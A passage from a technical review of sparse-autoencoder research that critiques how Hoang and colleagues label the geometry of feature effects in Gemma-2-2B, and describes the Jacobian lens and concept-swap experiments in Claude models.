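| Dimensions (k) | Energy in the first k directions | Share of direction k | Participation ratio | Share of direction k + 1 divided by share of direction k |
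|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.08 | at least 1.60 | at most 0.60 |
| 3 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.05 | at least 2.30 | at most 0.60 |
| 4 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.03 | at least 3.00 | at most 0.60 |
| 8 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.01 | at least 5.00 | at most 0.60 |

The smallest k that meets all four criteria determines the label. The share of direction k and the participation ratio keep a cloud that is almost a line from being labeled a plane. The final ratio requires the energy to drop after direction k, so that the subspace doesn't end at an arbitrary point in a gradual decline.

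Two of the spectra that Hoang and colleagues constructed as illustrations show how the thresholds work for a plane:

| Quantity for k = 2 | Threshold | Spectrum (0.91, 0.08, 0.01) | Spectrum (0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the first two directions | at least 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Share of the second direction | at least 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Participation ratio | at least 1.60 | 1.20 (fails) | 2.20 |
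| Third share divided by second | at most 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Hoang and colleagues describe the second direction of the spectrum that starts with 0.91 as weak, but its share of 0.08 is exactly at the threshold, so only the participation ratio rules out a plane. The third share, 0.01, is too small for a three-dimensional subspace. The cloud is mostly one-dimensional, and its label depends on how many effects point each way along the leading direction, which the spectrum doesn't show.

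The spectrum that starts with 0.50 can't be a ray or an axis, since its leading direction holds only half of the energy. It meets all four thresholds for a plane, so the study labels it one unless the mixture test has already found stable bundles in it, which the eigenvalues alone can't rule out.

A third example, (0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10), does not qualify as a plane because its first two directions hold only 65% of the energy. Hoang and colleagues use it to warn against reading a broad spectrum as a clean low-dimensional one. But it would still count as a subspace by their thresholds. Its first three directions hold exactly 90% of the energy, the minimum required, and it meets the other criteria. If rounding puts the three-direction total just below 90%, the spectrum qualifies with four dimensions.

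Testing only 2, 3, 4 and 8 dimensions also leaves some orderly clouds without a subspace label. A cloud that divides its energy equally among six directions is as orderly as a plane, but it gets no label. Its first four directions hold 67% of the energy, too little for k = 4, and its eighth direction holds none, which fails the requirement for k = 8.

The opposite error can occur when a feature has exactly eight usable contexts, the minimum. Eight mutually perpendicular effects have nothing in common, yet each direction holds 12.5% of the energy, together they hold 100%, and the participation ratio is 8. Hoang and colleagues treat directions beyond the number of contexts as having zero energy, so the ratio after direction 8 is 0. The cloud therefore meets every threshold for k = 8. With nine such effects, the first eight directions hold only 89% of the energy, and the cloud fails the test.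 A label of eight dimensions therefore means little for a feature measured in only eight contexts.

### Variation around an average

Some features may have a consistent average effect with smaller variation around it. If the average accounts for most of the energy, the variation can be too small for the subspace test to detect, even when it is very regular.

The last test subtracts the average of the normalised effects from each of them and analyses what is left. In terms of the similarity matrix, this replaces K with

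HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, and 11ᵀ is the matrix with 1 in every entry. At least 10% of the original energy must remain after the subtraction. The test then checks whether two, three or four directions account for at least 80% of the remaining energy, with a participation ratio of at least 1.50, 2.20 or 2.90 respectively.

For example, suppose every effect has 70% of its energy along one common direction and 30% in a plane perpendicular to it, spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvalue shares are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The mean pairwise cosine is about 0.70, too low for a ray. The leading direction holds less than the 80% of the energy required for an axis. The top two directions hold 85%, below the 90% threshold, and the participation ratio of 1.87 is too low for three dimensions. Subtracting the average effect leaves 30% of the energy, split equally between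 two directions. Unless the mixture test has already classified the cloud, it gets the label for two-dimensional variation around a mean.

This feature would be easier to steer with than most planes, because the common direction would be present on every new prompt and only the smaller part would need to be predicted.

### Clouds that pass no test

Three labels for the remaining features are easy to confuse, because all of them sound like a failure to find structure.

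"Insufficient effect evidence" means the measurement didn't yield enough data. A feature gets this label before any test if it has fewer than eight usable contexts, or if removing it had no measurable effect in more than 30% of the contexts tried. A feature with 20 contexts and no effect in seven of them gets the label under the second rule, even if the other 13 effects are perfectly aligned, because a direction that appears in only some contexts is a poor guide to the feature in general.

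"Unresolved high-dimensional or diffuse" is a positive finding. The tests ran, the cloud came close to none of the structures, and its eigenvalues met a condition for being spread over many directions or having a long tail. To detect a long tail, Hoang and colleagues compute a second count of dimensions from the entropy of the eigenvalue shares:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Like the participation ratio, the entropy count equals k when k directions share the energy equally, but small shares add more to the entropy count. A cloud has a long tail if its entropy count is more than 1.5 times its participation ratio. For example, if one direction holds half of the energy and 63 others divide the rest equally, the participation ratio is 3.9 and the entropy count is 15.9, so the cloud has a long tail.

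"Undefined geometry" means that the tests ran and neither a structure nor the condition for a diffuse cloud applied. The effects may be moderately concentrated without being clean enough for any label. It would be a mistake to count these features as diffuse, and equally a mistake to count them as nearly structured. (A further label, "geometry metrics unavailable", covers cases where the tests couldn't be computed.)

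After the strict tests, the procedure tries some weaker labels for partial evidence before it reaches these outcomes. It first tries one-dimensional diffuse, then a global subspace that narrowly misses the strict requirements, and then a variation around a mean that also narrowly misses them. Hoang and colleagues describe these labels in words but give no numerical thresholds for them or for what counts as high-dimensional. The thresholds determine which clouds are classified as unresolved and which as undefined, so a reader who wants to reproduce that division has to take them from the code.

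### Which parts are conventions

Hoang and colleagues call their thresholds reporting gates and don't claim they are universal constants. They don't report how the labels would change with other values. A feature with a mean cosine of 0.81 is labeled a ray, while a nearly identical one at 0.79 is not. The choice of threshold matters most for the rarer labels, where a few features near the threshold can noticeably change the total.

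The order of the tests is also a choice. For example, 64 effects might form two perpendicular bundles of 32, with a cosine of 0.9 between members of the same bundle. The first two directions hold 90.3% of the energy and the participation ratio is 2.45, so the cloud qualifies as a plane. It also qualifies as a mixture, and it is labeled a mixture because that test comes first. The stated reason for this order is that the more specific description is more informative, which seems right for someone planning to steer. However, a count of planes then leaves out the planes that contain bundles.

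Cosines between uncentred logits are another convention, and probably the easiest to test, because centring the effects requires no new runs of the model. If m is the average row of the output matrix and V is the size of the vocabulary, replacing G with

G − V m mᵀ

gives the cosines between centred effects. In the example with three tokens, m is (2/3, 2/3), and the cosine between the two effects changes from 0.5 to −0.5. A vocabulary of three exaggerates the change, but the same correction for Gemma needs only the saved vectors and one new matrix. The mixture fits would have to be repeated on centred effects.

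Hoang and colleagues assign labels using the full set of contexts, and most of their stability checks only determine how much confidence a label gets. For an axis or a subspace with at least 32 contexts, they draw 20 subsets containing 75% of the contexts, find the leading subspace of each, and measure the largest angle between it and the original. This angle must be no more than 30 degrees for one or two dimensions, or 35 degrees for more, in roughly 90% or more of the subsets. They also leave out single contexts or groups of related ones and check whether the same label and dimension would still qualify.

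A result that passes the stability check is "accepted" if it has 32 or more contexts and "exploratory" if it has fewer. A result that fails is marked "unstable" but keeps its label. For example, eight perpendicular effects can't span eight dimensions once one is left out, so the check should mark that result as unstable, but the totals would still count the feature as having an eight-dimensional subspace. The mixture label is the exception, because its stability condition is part of the test itself.

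Large differences in effect size also leave a feature's label unchanged. If the standard deviation of the effect sizes exceeds their mean, the study only adds a warning that the strength of the effect varies. The constructed ray with effect sizes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10 would get this warning, because the standard deviation is 1.7 times the mean, but it would still be labeled a ray.

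## What the Gemma study found for copying features and for country features

Hoang and colleagues applied their procedure to two groups of features that they expected to behave differently, which they called value-like and pointer-like. The names come from programming, where a value is stored data and a pointer refers to where that data is stored. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies. One might expect a value-like feature to push the output the same way in every prompt, and a pointer-like feature to push it towards a different word each time.

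Almost no copying or country feature moves the model's output along one direction. Country features have low-dimensional effects more often than copying features do, but some of that difference may come from how many contexts each label is based on.

### Features that stay active throughout a task

The pointer-like candidates come from four tasks in which the prompt shows the model what to do. In the copying task, a string of random words such as "attorney impair georgia all berry" appears early in the prompt, followed by "enlarged". The prompt ends by repeating the string, and the correct answer is "enlarged". In the word-label task, the prompt links sets of trigger words to labels, for example "produce" and "smell" to "find". One set then appears among unrelated words in the query, and the model has to give that set's label.

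The fictional-rule task, which Hoang and colleagues adapted from a reasoning test called PrOntoQA, uses invented words. After examples in which every "storpist" is a "stopin", the model has to complete "Siomdu is a storpist. Every storpist is a". In the translation task, the prompt lists a few English words with their German equivalents, and the model has to give the German for "apple". Hoang and colleagues treat translation as a hybrid, because the prompt sets the format but the model must already know the word "Apfel".

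For each task, the Gemma study built 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt families. The examples in a family share a template, a set of demonstrations or a mapping. The study kept only examples that have a single-token answer and that Gemma-2-2B answers correctly. To qualify, a feature had to be active at the last token before the answer on at least 90% of all examples. It also had to be active on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the families, which rules out features that respond to the particular words of some prompts.

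Between 4 and 78 features qualified for each combination of task and SAE, for a total of 239 selections. Some features qualified for several tasks, so the number of distinct features is smaller. In the TopK SAE, for example, the 5 copying features and 9 word-label features have an overlap of 0.40 (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets), so 4 of the copying features are also word-label features. In the ReLU SAE, overlap never exceeds 0.13.

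This rule selects features that are active during a task, whether or not they help with it, so a feature that is active on nearly all text would qualify for all four tasks.

### Removing a whole set at once

To test whether the selected features matter, Hoang and colleagues removed all the features in each set at once, at the last position of the prompt, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. They used only examples that the intact model gets right, so the starting accuracy is 100%. They also removed 20 control sets of the same size, whose features activate about as often and as strongly. Each cell below gives the accuracy after removing the selected set, then the average for the control sets, with the number of features in brackets.

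| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7%; 98.3% (5) | 65.1%; 95.7% (5) | 64.3%; 95.8% (4) |
| Word labels | 76.5%; 93.4% (25) | 18.4%; 93.6% (9) | 19.9%; 94.7% (14) |
| Fictional rules | 71.3%; 94.4% (78) | 47.1%; 95.7% (22) | 17.9%; 92.1% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9%; 98.7% (27) | 72.9%; 98.2% (14) | 66.0%; 97.5% (16) |

Removing the selected set did more damage than removing a control set in all twelve cases. The difference was largest in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Nine TopK features, out of more than 65,000, accounted for most of the model's ability to do the word-label task at this position. In the ReLU SAE, removing the five copying features did little damage.

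The controls may not be perfectly matched. The selected set includes every feature that met the selection rule, so the controls had to come from features that failed it. If Hoang and colleagues measured activation frequency on the same prompts, the control features were probably active a little less often. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

A more important limit, which Hoang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a joint ablation does not measure the effect of each feature separately. One or two of the nine word-label features could be responsible for nearly the whole drop. The geometry labels below describe features one at a time and count all nine equally, so some labels may describe features that have little effect on their own.

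### Country features from a learned mask

The value-like candidates come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity inside a model without changing the others. Its Llama-2-7B version has 800 cities and 90 prompt templates for them. Hoang and colleagues used the country attribute, with prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of".

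In the test, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt about Tokyo, records the strengths of certain SAE features, and sets those features to the same strengths in a prompt about Paris. If the features carry only the country, the model should now answer "Japan" when asked for the country of Paris, but should still place Paris in Europe when asked for its continent. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran this kind of test on the country and continent of cities in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*.

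*SAEBench* uses a learned mask from earlier work to choose which features to swap. The mask has an entry for every feature in the dictionary, and training adjusts the entries until swapping the chosen features changes the country but preserves the other attributes. The aim is to find the smallest set of features that has this effect.

Hoang and colleagues started from 5,000 prompts about cities. Using the mask, they selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. They kept the 10,632 features that were active in at least eight contexts (7,715 from ReLU, 1,167 from TopK and 1,750 from Matryoshka).

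None of the pointer-like features is in the country set of the same SAE. Chance would not produce this, since the ReLU mask covers 20% of the dictionary and would be expected to include about 15 of the 78 ReLU features for fictional rules. The selection methods may explain the separation. A feature that is about equally active for every city contributes nothing to a swap, so the mask is unlikely to include it, whereas the pointer-like rule requires a feature to be active almost all the time.

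### Few rays in either group

The table gives the labels for both groups. It combines the pointer-like selections from all three SAEs and all four tasks.

| Label | Country, ReLU | Country, TopK | Country, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 | 159 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 | 74 |
| Subspace of 3, 4 or 8 dimensions | 795 | 243 | 352 | 3 |
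| Low-dimensional variation around a mean | 278 | 165 | 164 | 0 |
| Two-dimensional subspace | 3 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| One-dimensional diffuse | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Directed ray | 5 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Axis | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of directions | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 country features (0.2%) are directed rays. The ReLU SAE lowers this share because it supplies nearly three quarters of the features but only 5 of the rays. In the TopK SAE, 1.2% of country features are directed rays, compared with 1.3% of features in the pointer-like selections. Country features are therefore no more likely than pointer-like ones to act along one direction, contrary to what the value-like idea suggests. The pointer-like selections contain only three rays, too few to show that pointer-like features are more likely to act this way.

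The effects of country features lie in a few dimensions more often than those of copying features. Hoang and colleagues add up four categories: subspaces of 3, 4 or 8 dimensions, two-dimensional subspaces, variation around a mean, and one-dimensional diffuse clouds. Together these hold 14.0% of the country features in the ReLU SAE, 36.3% in the TopK SAE and 30.3% in the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 3 of the 239 pointer-like selections (1.3%).

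Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as predominantly diffuse. This is true of the 80 selections for which the procedure found a recognisable shape, 74 of which are diffuse. The other 159, two thirds of the total, are undefined (neither structured nor clearly diffuse), and they say their claims shouldn't be extended to such cases. Among the country features, 56% are undefined and 24% are diffuse.

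Translation, the hybrid task, does not fall between the two groups, as it should if the amount of stored knowledge determines how orderly the effects are. All 57 translation selections are undefined or diffuse, and the six pointer-like selections with a clearer shape come from the word-label and fictional-rule tasks.

### Why copying effects might scatter

Hoang and colleagues attribute the scatter to the answer changing between prompts. A feature can perform the same function in each prompt but need to raise a different logit, as when it copies "apple" in one and "car" in another. In the translation task, the language stays fixed within a family, but each source word requires a different output.

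The choice of prompts could change the shape of the cloud of effects even if the feature always does the same thing. Suppose that removing a copying feature always lowers the logit of the correct answer by 2 and changes nothing else. Over 64 prompts with 64 different answers, every pair of effects is perpendicular and the participation ratio is 64, the highest possible value. If the 64 prompts have only four answers, each correct in 16 of them, the effects form four tight bundles. If the answer is "apple" every time, they form a perfect ray.

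This explanation could be tested directly by measuring a copying feature's effects on many different prompts that all have the answer "apple". If the explanation is right, those effects should align much better than effects across prompts with different answers. Hoang and colleagues don't report this comparison or how much of each effect falls on the correct answer. Their result is consistent with the explanation, but the effects could also vary in direction because a single feature's contribution is weak and mostly noise, or because later layers change its direction for reasons unrelated to the answer.

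The narrow range of right answers may also help the country features. A feature that is active only for French cities appears only in prompts where the right country is France, so its contexts all share a target. That shared target is arguably what makes a feature value-like, but a fair comparison would then give the copying features one too.

Country features still rarely form rays, so a common target can't be enough to produce one. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one phrasing, shift the model towards "Spanish" in another, and change something grammatical in a third. They did not observe these effects.

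### Does the number of contexts explain the difference?

When a feature has few contexts, almost any cloud of effects fits into a few dimensions. As the previous section showed, even eight unrelated effects from eight contexts qualify as an eight-dimensional subspace. If country features typically have few contexts and pointer-like features have many, the number of contexts could produce part of the difference between the groups. Hoang and colleagues don't examine this possibility, so the check that follows is our own.

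Each pointer-like feature was active on at least 45,000 of the 50,000 examples for its task, so each should reach the limit of 64 contexts per feature. The country features are much less active. Of the 19,382 features that the masks chose, 8,750 (45%) had fewer than eight usable contexts. The rest have between 8 and 64, and many are probably near the bottom of that range, because a feature for a small country would be active for only a few cities.

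Hoang and colleagues don't publish the number of contexts per feature, and they combine subspaces of 3, 4 and 8 dimensions in one column. Their code repository doesn't include the results, so anyone who wants the exact counts has to run the experiment again.

The published thresholds do show how strong the effect of sample size can be. With exactly eight contexts, two of the four conditions for an eight-dimensional subspace hold automatically. The first eight directions contain all the energy, and there is no ninth direction to spoil the drop. Of the other two, the participation ratio is the more demanding. For n effects it equals

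n / (1 + (n − 1)q),

where q is the average squared cosine between different effects. With n = 8, the ratio reaches the required 5 whenever q is at most 0.086, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.29 in either direction. The remaining condition is only that the eighth direction hold at least 1% of the energy. Most clouds of weakly related effects should pass, so most of the diffuse copying features would probably count as eight-dimensional subspaces if Hoang and colleagues had measured them in eight contexts.

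The problem isn't limited to exactly eight contexts. Consider a feature whose effects each have 70% of their energy in the same four dimensions, spread evenly, and 30% in a direction unique to that context. The shared part averages to zero across contexts, and the mixture test finds no stable bundles. We can work out its label for different numbers of contexts:

| Contexts | Energy in the first four directions | Label from the strict tests |
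|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | Eight-dimensional subspace |
| 12 | 80% | Four-dimensional variation around a mean |
| 64 | 72% | None |

The feature is the same in every row. With few contexts, the unshared parts of the effects take up fewer dimensions, so the leading directions capture more of their energy. At 12 contexts, subtracting the average raises the share of the first four directions to 82%, just above the 80% required by the test for variation around a mean. With 64 contexts, the feature fails every strict test and gets one of the weaker labels or none.

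Some of the published totals point the same way. The SAEs in which more of the chosen features lack contexts also have more low-dimensional labels among the features that remain:

| SAE | Chosen features with fewer than eight contexts | Low-dimensional labels among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 40% | 14.0% |
| Matryoshka | 52% | 30.3% |
| TopK | 59% | 36.3% |

One would expect this order if small samples were creating the labels, since an SAE that leaves many features below eight contexts probably leaves many others just above eight. Three SAEs are too few to settle the question, and they differ in other ways. There are at least enough features for the explanation to be possible. The column for 3, 4 or 8 dimensions holds 1,390 country features. If the 8,750 features with too few contexts were spread evenly over the counts from 0 to 7, there would be about 1,100 at each count, and a similar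 number at each of eight and nine would be enough to fill the column. But many of the 8,750 may never have been active, which would make the true number near eight smaller than this estimate.

We therefore can't say how much of the contrast between 19% of country features and 1.3% of pointer-like selections is real. To find out, someone could draw eight to twenty contexts at random from each pointer-like cloud after a rerun, matching the counts for the country features, and label the clouds again without further runs of the language model. Comparing only features with at least 32 contexts would also help. Hoang and colleagues already use that number to separate accepted labels from exploratory ones.

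Sample size can't explain why rays are so rare. With fewer contexts, the mean pairwise cosine doesn't tend to fall. It only becomes noisier, which should push a few extra features over the 0.80 threshold by chance. The low count of rays also agrees with Duan's finding that steering the same model produces effects with low cosines. Two-dimensional subspaces, which make up just 27 of the 10,632 country features, are also less vulnerable to small samples, since the first two of eight perpendicular directions hold only 25% of the energy.

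### What the mask selects

The features the mask selects may also not represent countries, so the term "country feature" could be misleading. In the ReLU SAE, the mask selects a fifth of the dictionary, which seems too many for a method meant to find a smallest set. Many of the selected features are active in fewer than eight contexts, so they can't contribute much to swaps across thousands of prompts. The mask most likely includes a core of useful features and a great many that make no difference.

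Even the smallest mask has 2,828 features, more than the activation's 2,304 dimensions. Only the active features matter in any one prompt, but with so many directions, a swap could change the activation in almost any way that reduces the training loss. Success on the benchmark would then show that the features together can encode the country, but not that any single feature does.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this kind of worry by training SAEs with parts that stay random. They worked mainly at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features. In one version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns. In another, the encoder stays random, so chance largely determines which contexts activate a feature. In a third, the decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine of at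 least 0.8 with their random starting values. They then scored each SAE on RAVEL:

| BatchTopK SAE | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions close to random | up to 0.78 |
| Random encoder | 0.63 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score isn't enough to tell learned features from a large supply of random vectors. But the scores of the fully random versions are less impressive when compared with leaving the model alone. The RAVEL score averages how often the country changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. Leaving the model alone would never change the country and would always preserve the other attributes, so it would score about 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 to 0.24 above that baseline, and the one with random decoder directions scores 0.07 to 0.12 above it, between a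 third and a half as much, so learned directions clearly help.

The version with nearly random directions matches full training, but its directions can still learn a good deal. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This SAE may therefore contain much of the same information as an ordinary one, mixed with a large random component.

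Noise in the benchmark doesn't account for the gaps between these scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one SAE for the same Gemma layer five times with different random seeds. The combined RAVEL score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the part that measures whether the country changes had a standard deviation of 0.019. If the combined score is the average of the two parts, the other part must have moved in the opposite direction by almost the same amount. Each run apparently ended with a different balance between changing the country and preserving everything else, so each mask may have contained somewhat different features. Chanin doesn't report how much the masks overlap, and neither do Hoang and colleagues, whose country labels depend on the mask they obtained.

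The experiments with random SAEs mean that, in the FEGA results, a feature's inclusion in the mask is only weak evidence that it is value-like. Some of the 10,632 features probably stand for countries. Others may be unrelated to countries, and there is no reason to expect their effects to be orderly, so including them would lower the share of structured clouds. This error would reduce the contrast between the groups, whereas the small samples increase it.

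### Where in the prompt the effect is read

An SAE acts on one position at a time, and it is unclear which position Hoang and colleagues used for the country prompts. In the four in-context tasks, the features had to be active at the last token before the answer. For RAVEL, Hoang and colleagues refer only to a "task-specific analysis position", where they both replace the activation and read the logits.

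The benchmark offers two candidate positions. Korznikov and colleagues describe the swap as taking place at the city's name. *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark that includes RAVEL, tests both the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt.

If Hoang and colleagues removed features at "Paris" and read the logits there, those logits predict the word after "Paris", which is "is" in the example prompt. The effects would then have little to do with naming a country, so the explanation in terms of "Japan" and "Spanish" would not apply. If they worked at the last token of the prompt, the logits do concern the country. But the mask chose the features for what they do at the city's name, and a feature that is active there may be inactive several words later, which could be one reason so many chosen features have few contexts. In either case, the position differs between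 selection and effect, a problem that doesn't arise for the pointer-like features.

The code should show which position the study used. Until someone reports it, the country labels describe only how certain features affect the next token at an unknown position in a sentence about a city, not necessarily how they affect the model's answer.

### No comparison with random directions

Neither group of features has a baseline for its geometry. Hoang and colleagues compare joint ablations with matched control features, but they don't report geometry labels for control features or random directions. In the one-layer model from 2023, any direction produces effects close to a ray. At layer 12 of Gemma, nobody has published what share of random directions would get each label.

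Without that number, it is hard to say what the SAE contributes. If random directions also produced 0.2% rays and 19% low-dimensional clouds in the same contexts, the labels would reflect Gemma's later layers and the sample sizes, and not the SAE's training. If random directions produced no structure, the low-dimensional country features would be much more convincing. One could run this control by replacing the feature's decoder direction with a random one of the same length, subtracting it at the same strengths in the same contexts, and labeling the result.

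Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with random decoder directions, which would be another suitable control. These SAEs act at the same layer and have about as many features, and the mask can select from them as usual. Applying FEGA to them would show whether features that the mask picks from a random dictionary have equally orderly effects.

A comparison like this would also help with the opposite problem, that scattered effects might come from a poor dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. If Gemma's SAEs are similarly inaccurate, a decoder direction may blend several of the model's own features. Removing it would then take away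 a little of each, and different parts of the blend could matter in different contexts, so the effects would scatter even if each of the model's own features acted along a single direction. The experiment used artificial data and no language model, so this is only a possibility for Gemma.

### Limits that the study states

Hoang and colleagues tested one model, one layer and one dictionary size, on prompts designed to separate stored knowledge from in-context operations. They acknowledge that ordinary text may mix the two within one computation, and that a label applies to a feature only over the contexts they sampled. They also say their stability checks can't correct for how they chose the features and prompts.

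The last limitation Hoang and colleagues discuss is that they measured effects on the logits. Logits determine the prediction, but an effect passes through 13 layers before reaching them, so a feature whose logit effects look diffuse may have a simple effect close to the SAE. For instance, removing a copying feature might always weaken the same next-layer signal that controls where an attention head attends, and the effects might separate only after the head retrieves a different word in each prompt. They propose repeating the analysis at successive layers to see where an effect that starts along one direction begins to spread.

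## The Jacobian lens: an average direction and what the average leaves out

Even if a feature's effects on the logits point in a different direction in every prompt, they have an average, and a single matrix can estimate that average for every direction at a layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed such a matrix for Anthropic's Claude models and called the method the Jacobian lens. Comparing a feature's effect in one prompt with this average separates the feature's general effect from the part specific to that prompt.

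### Averaging over a thousand prompts

Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's pretraining data. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation h at position t changes the final residual-stream vector x at that position and at every later one. They then averaged these Jacobians:

L = average of ∂x(t′)/∂h(t) over prompts and over all positions t and t′ ≥ t

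Multiplying a feature's decoder direction d by L and then by the output matrix U gives ULd, a first-order estimate of the feature's average effect on the logits, ignoring the final normalisation.

Replacing L with the identity matrix gives the token readout, Ud, which ignores how the later blocks respond to a push. The lens includes their average response. A response that is much the same in most prompts remains in the average, while responses that differ from prompt to prompt largely cancel.

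Each row of UL is a lens vector, the direction at that layer that raises one token's logit fastest on average. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, these vectors are nearly perpendicular to the corresponding rows of U. The cosine between them rises to about 0.7 a little past the middle of the model and approaches 1 in the last layers. The correction matters most in the layers between the first third and the last few. On one prompt that requires several steps of reasoning, the lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The token readout gives fragments such as "vah" at first, then "Mars" and "red" in the later layers.

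Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian across prompts because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to produce a word with how that prompt uses the word. The average is meant to isolate the disposition. As few as ten prompts were enough for the lens to beat the token readout at finding such intermediate concepts. Some prompts have much larger Jacobians and so weigh more in the average, but using medians instead made little difference.

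The average also includes effects at other positions, whereas the clouds in earlier sections include only effects at the position of the intervention. In a sequence of 128 tokens, only 1.6% of the pairs of positions have t′ = t, although the effect for each of those pairs may be much larger than for the rest. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results also hold for a version restricted to the present token.

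### The average and the remainder

A feature's logit effect in context c can be written as

e(c) = m + r(c),

where m is the average effect and r(c) is the remainder for that context. The remainders average to zero, so the energy splits cleanly:

average of |e(c)|² = |m|² + average of |r(c)|².

The toy case from the first section had effects (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their average is (0.67, 0.67), and the remainders are (0.33, −0.67), (−0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.33). The average accounts for two thirds of the energy and the remainders for the other third.

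If the remainders are small, the effects lie close to a ray, and multiplying d by two fixed matrices predicts which logits will move on a new prompt. The average still describes the effect of steering over many prompts if the remainders are large, but it predicts little about the next prompt. For the constructed copying feature in the previous section, whose removal lowered a different logit in each of 64 prompts, the average accounts for only 1/64 of the energy.

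Duan's low scores for Gemma-2-2B imply large remainders but don't determine whether those remainders follow a pattern. Large remainders can still lie along a single axis, as they do when effects split evenly between its two ends.

Through most of Claude's network, the lens predicts the model's next token even less well than the token readout does, which is an indirect sign that the average leaves out a lot. Gurnee and colleagues don't count this against the lens, because they want it to find intermediate concepts, not predict the output. The comparison also doesn't measure what the average leaves out, since it applies the lens to whole activations, and even the exact Jacobian for a prompt would not reproduce the model's output.

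### An earlier map of average effects

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) had already fitted a matrix of average effects for Gemma-2-2B, using generated text instead of derivatives. They steered at layer 12 with 50,000 decoder directions, each at a strength that raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. They then ran the generated texts back through the model and recorded how much the average activations of 16,384 features in a second SAE had changed. They fitted a linear function from the steering vector to these changes.

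Some features mainly increased the activation of other features. One feature is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another is active on "say" and increased the activation of a feature for "hello". Both effects make sense as continuations, as when the feature for "primary" produced "school".

Chalnev and colleagues used the matrix to choose better steering vectors. For each target feature, they took the direction that the matrix associates most strongly with that feature and subtracted a correction for effects common to most steering vectors. GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting texts for topic and coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings. Averaged over nine topics, at the best strength for each, the scores were:

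| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's own decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference between activations on contrasting prompts | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| Direction chosen with the fitted matrix | 0.360 | 0.338 |

An average can therefore be useful for steering even if it leaves out the variation between prompts. But when Chalnev and colleagues inverted the matrix to find the vector for a given pattern of effects, the method scored only 0.120 in the smaller model, slightly below the decoder direction. They also fitted the matrix to feature activations in generated text, so the fit doesn't show whether a feature moves the logits the same way in each context.

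### Replacing France with China

Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment in which the part that depends on the prompt is easy to interpret. They wrote prompts to elicit different facts about the same country, such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of". For every prompt, they used the same procedure, swapping the amounts of the "France" and "China" lens vectors in the activation at every position in a band of intermediate layers.

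If v_F and v_C are the two lens vectors, and the activation contains them in amounts f and c, the swap changes the activation by

(f − c)(v_C − v_F).

At each layer, the swap pushes along one fixed direction, from France towards China, and the context determines only how far. This is similar to steering with a single feature, except that the swap acts at many positions and layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, after the swap, the model answered "Beijing" when asked for the capital, "Chinese" for the language, "Asia" for the continent and "Yuan" for the currency. By construction, the "China" lens vector makes the word "China" more likely on average, but none of these four answers was "China". Someone who knew only the average effect would have predicted the wrong word each time, and would have needed to read the question to name the right one.

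The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 pairs of original and replacement concepts per question. A swap succeeded if the answer for the replacement concept became the model's most likely next token.

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

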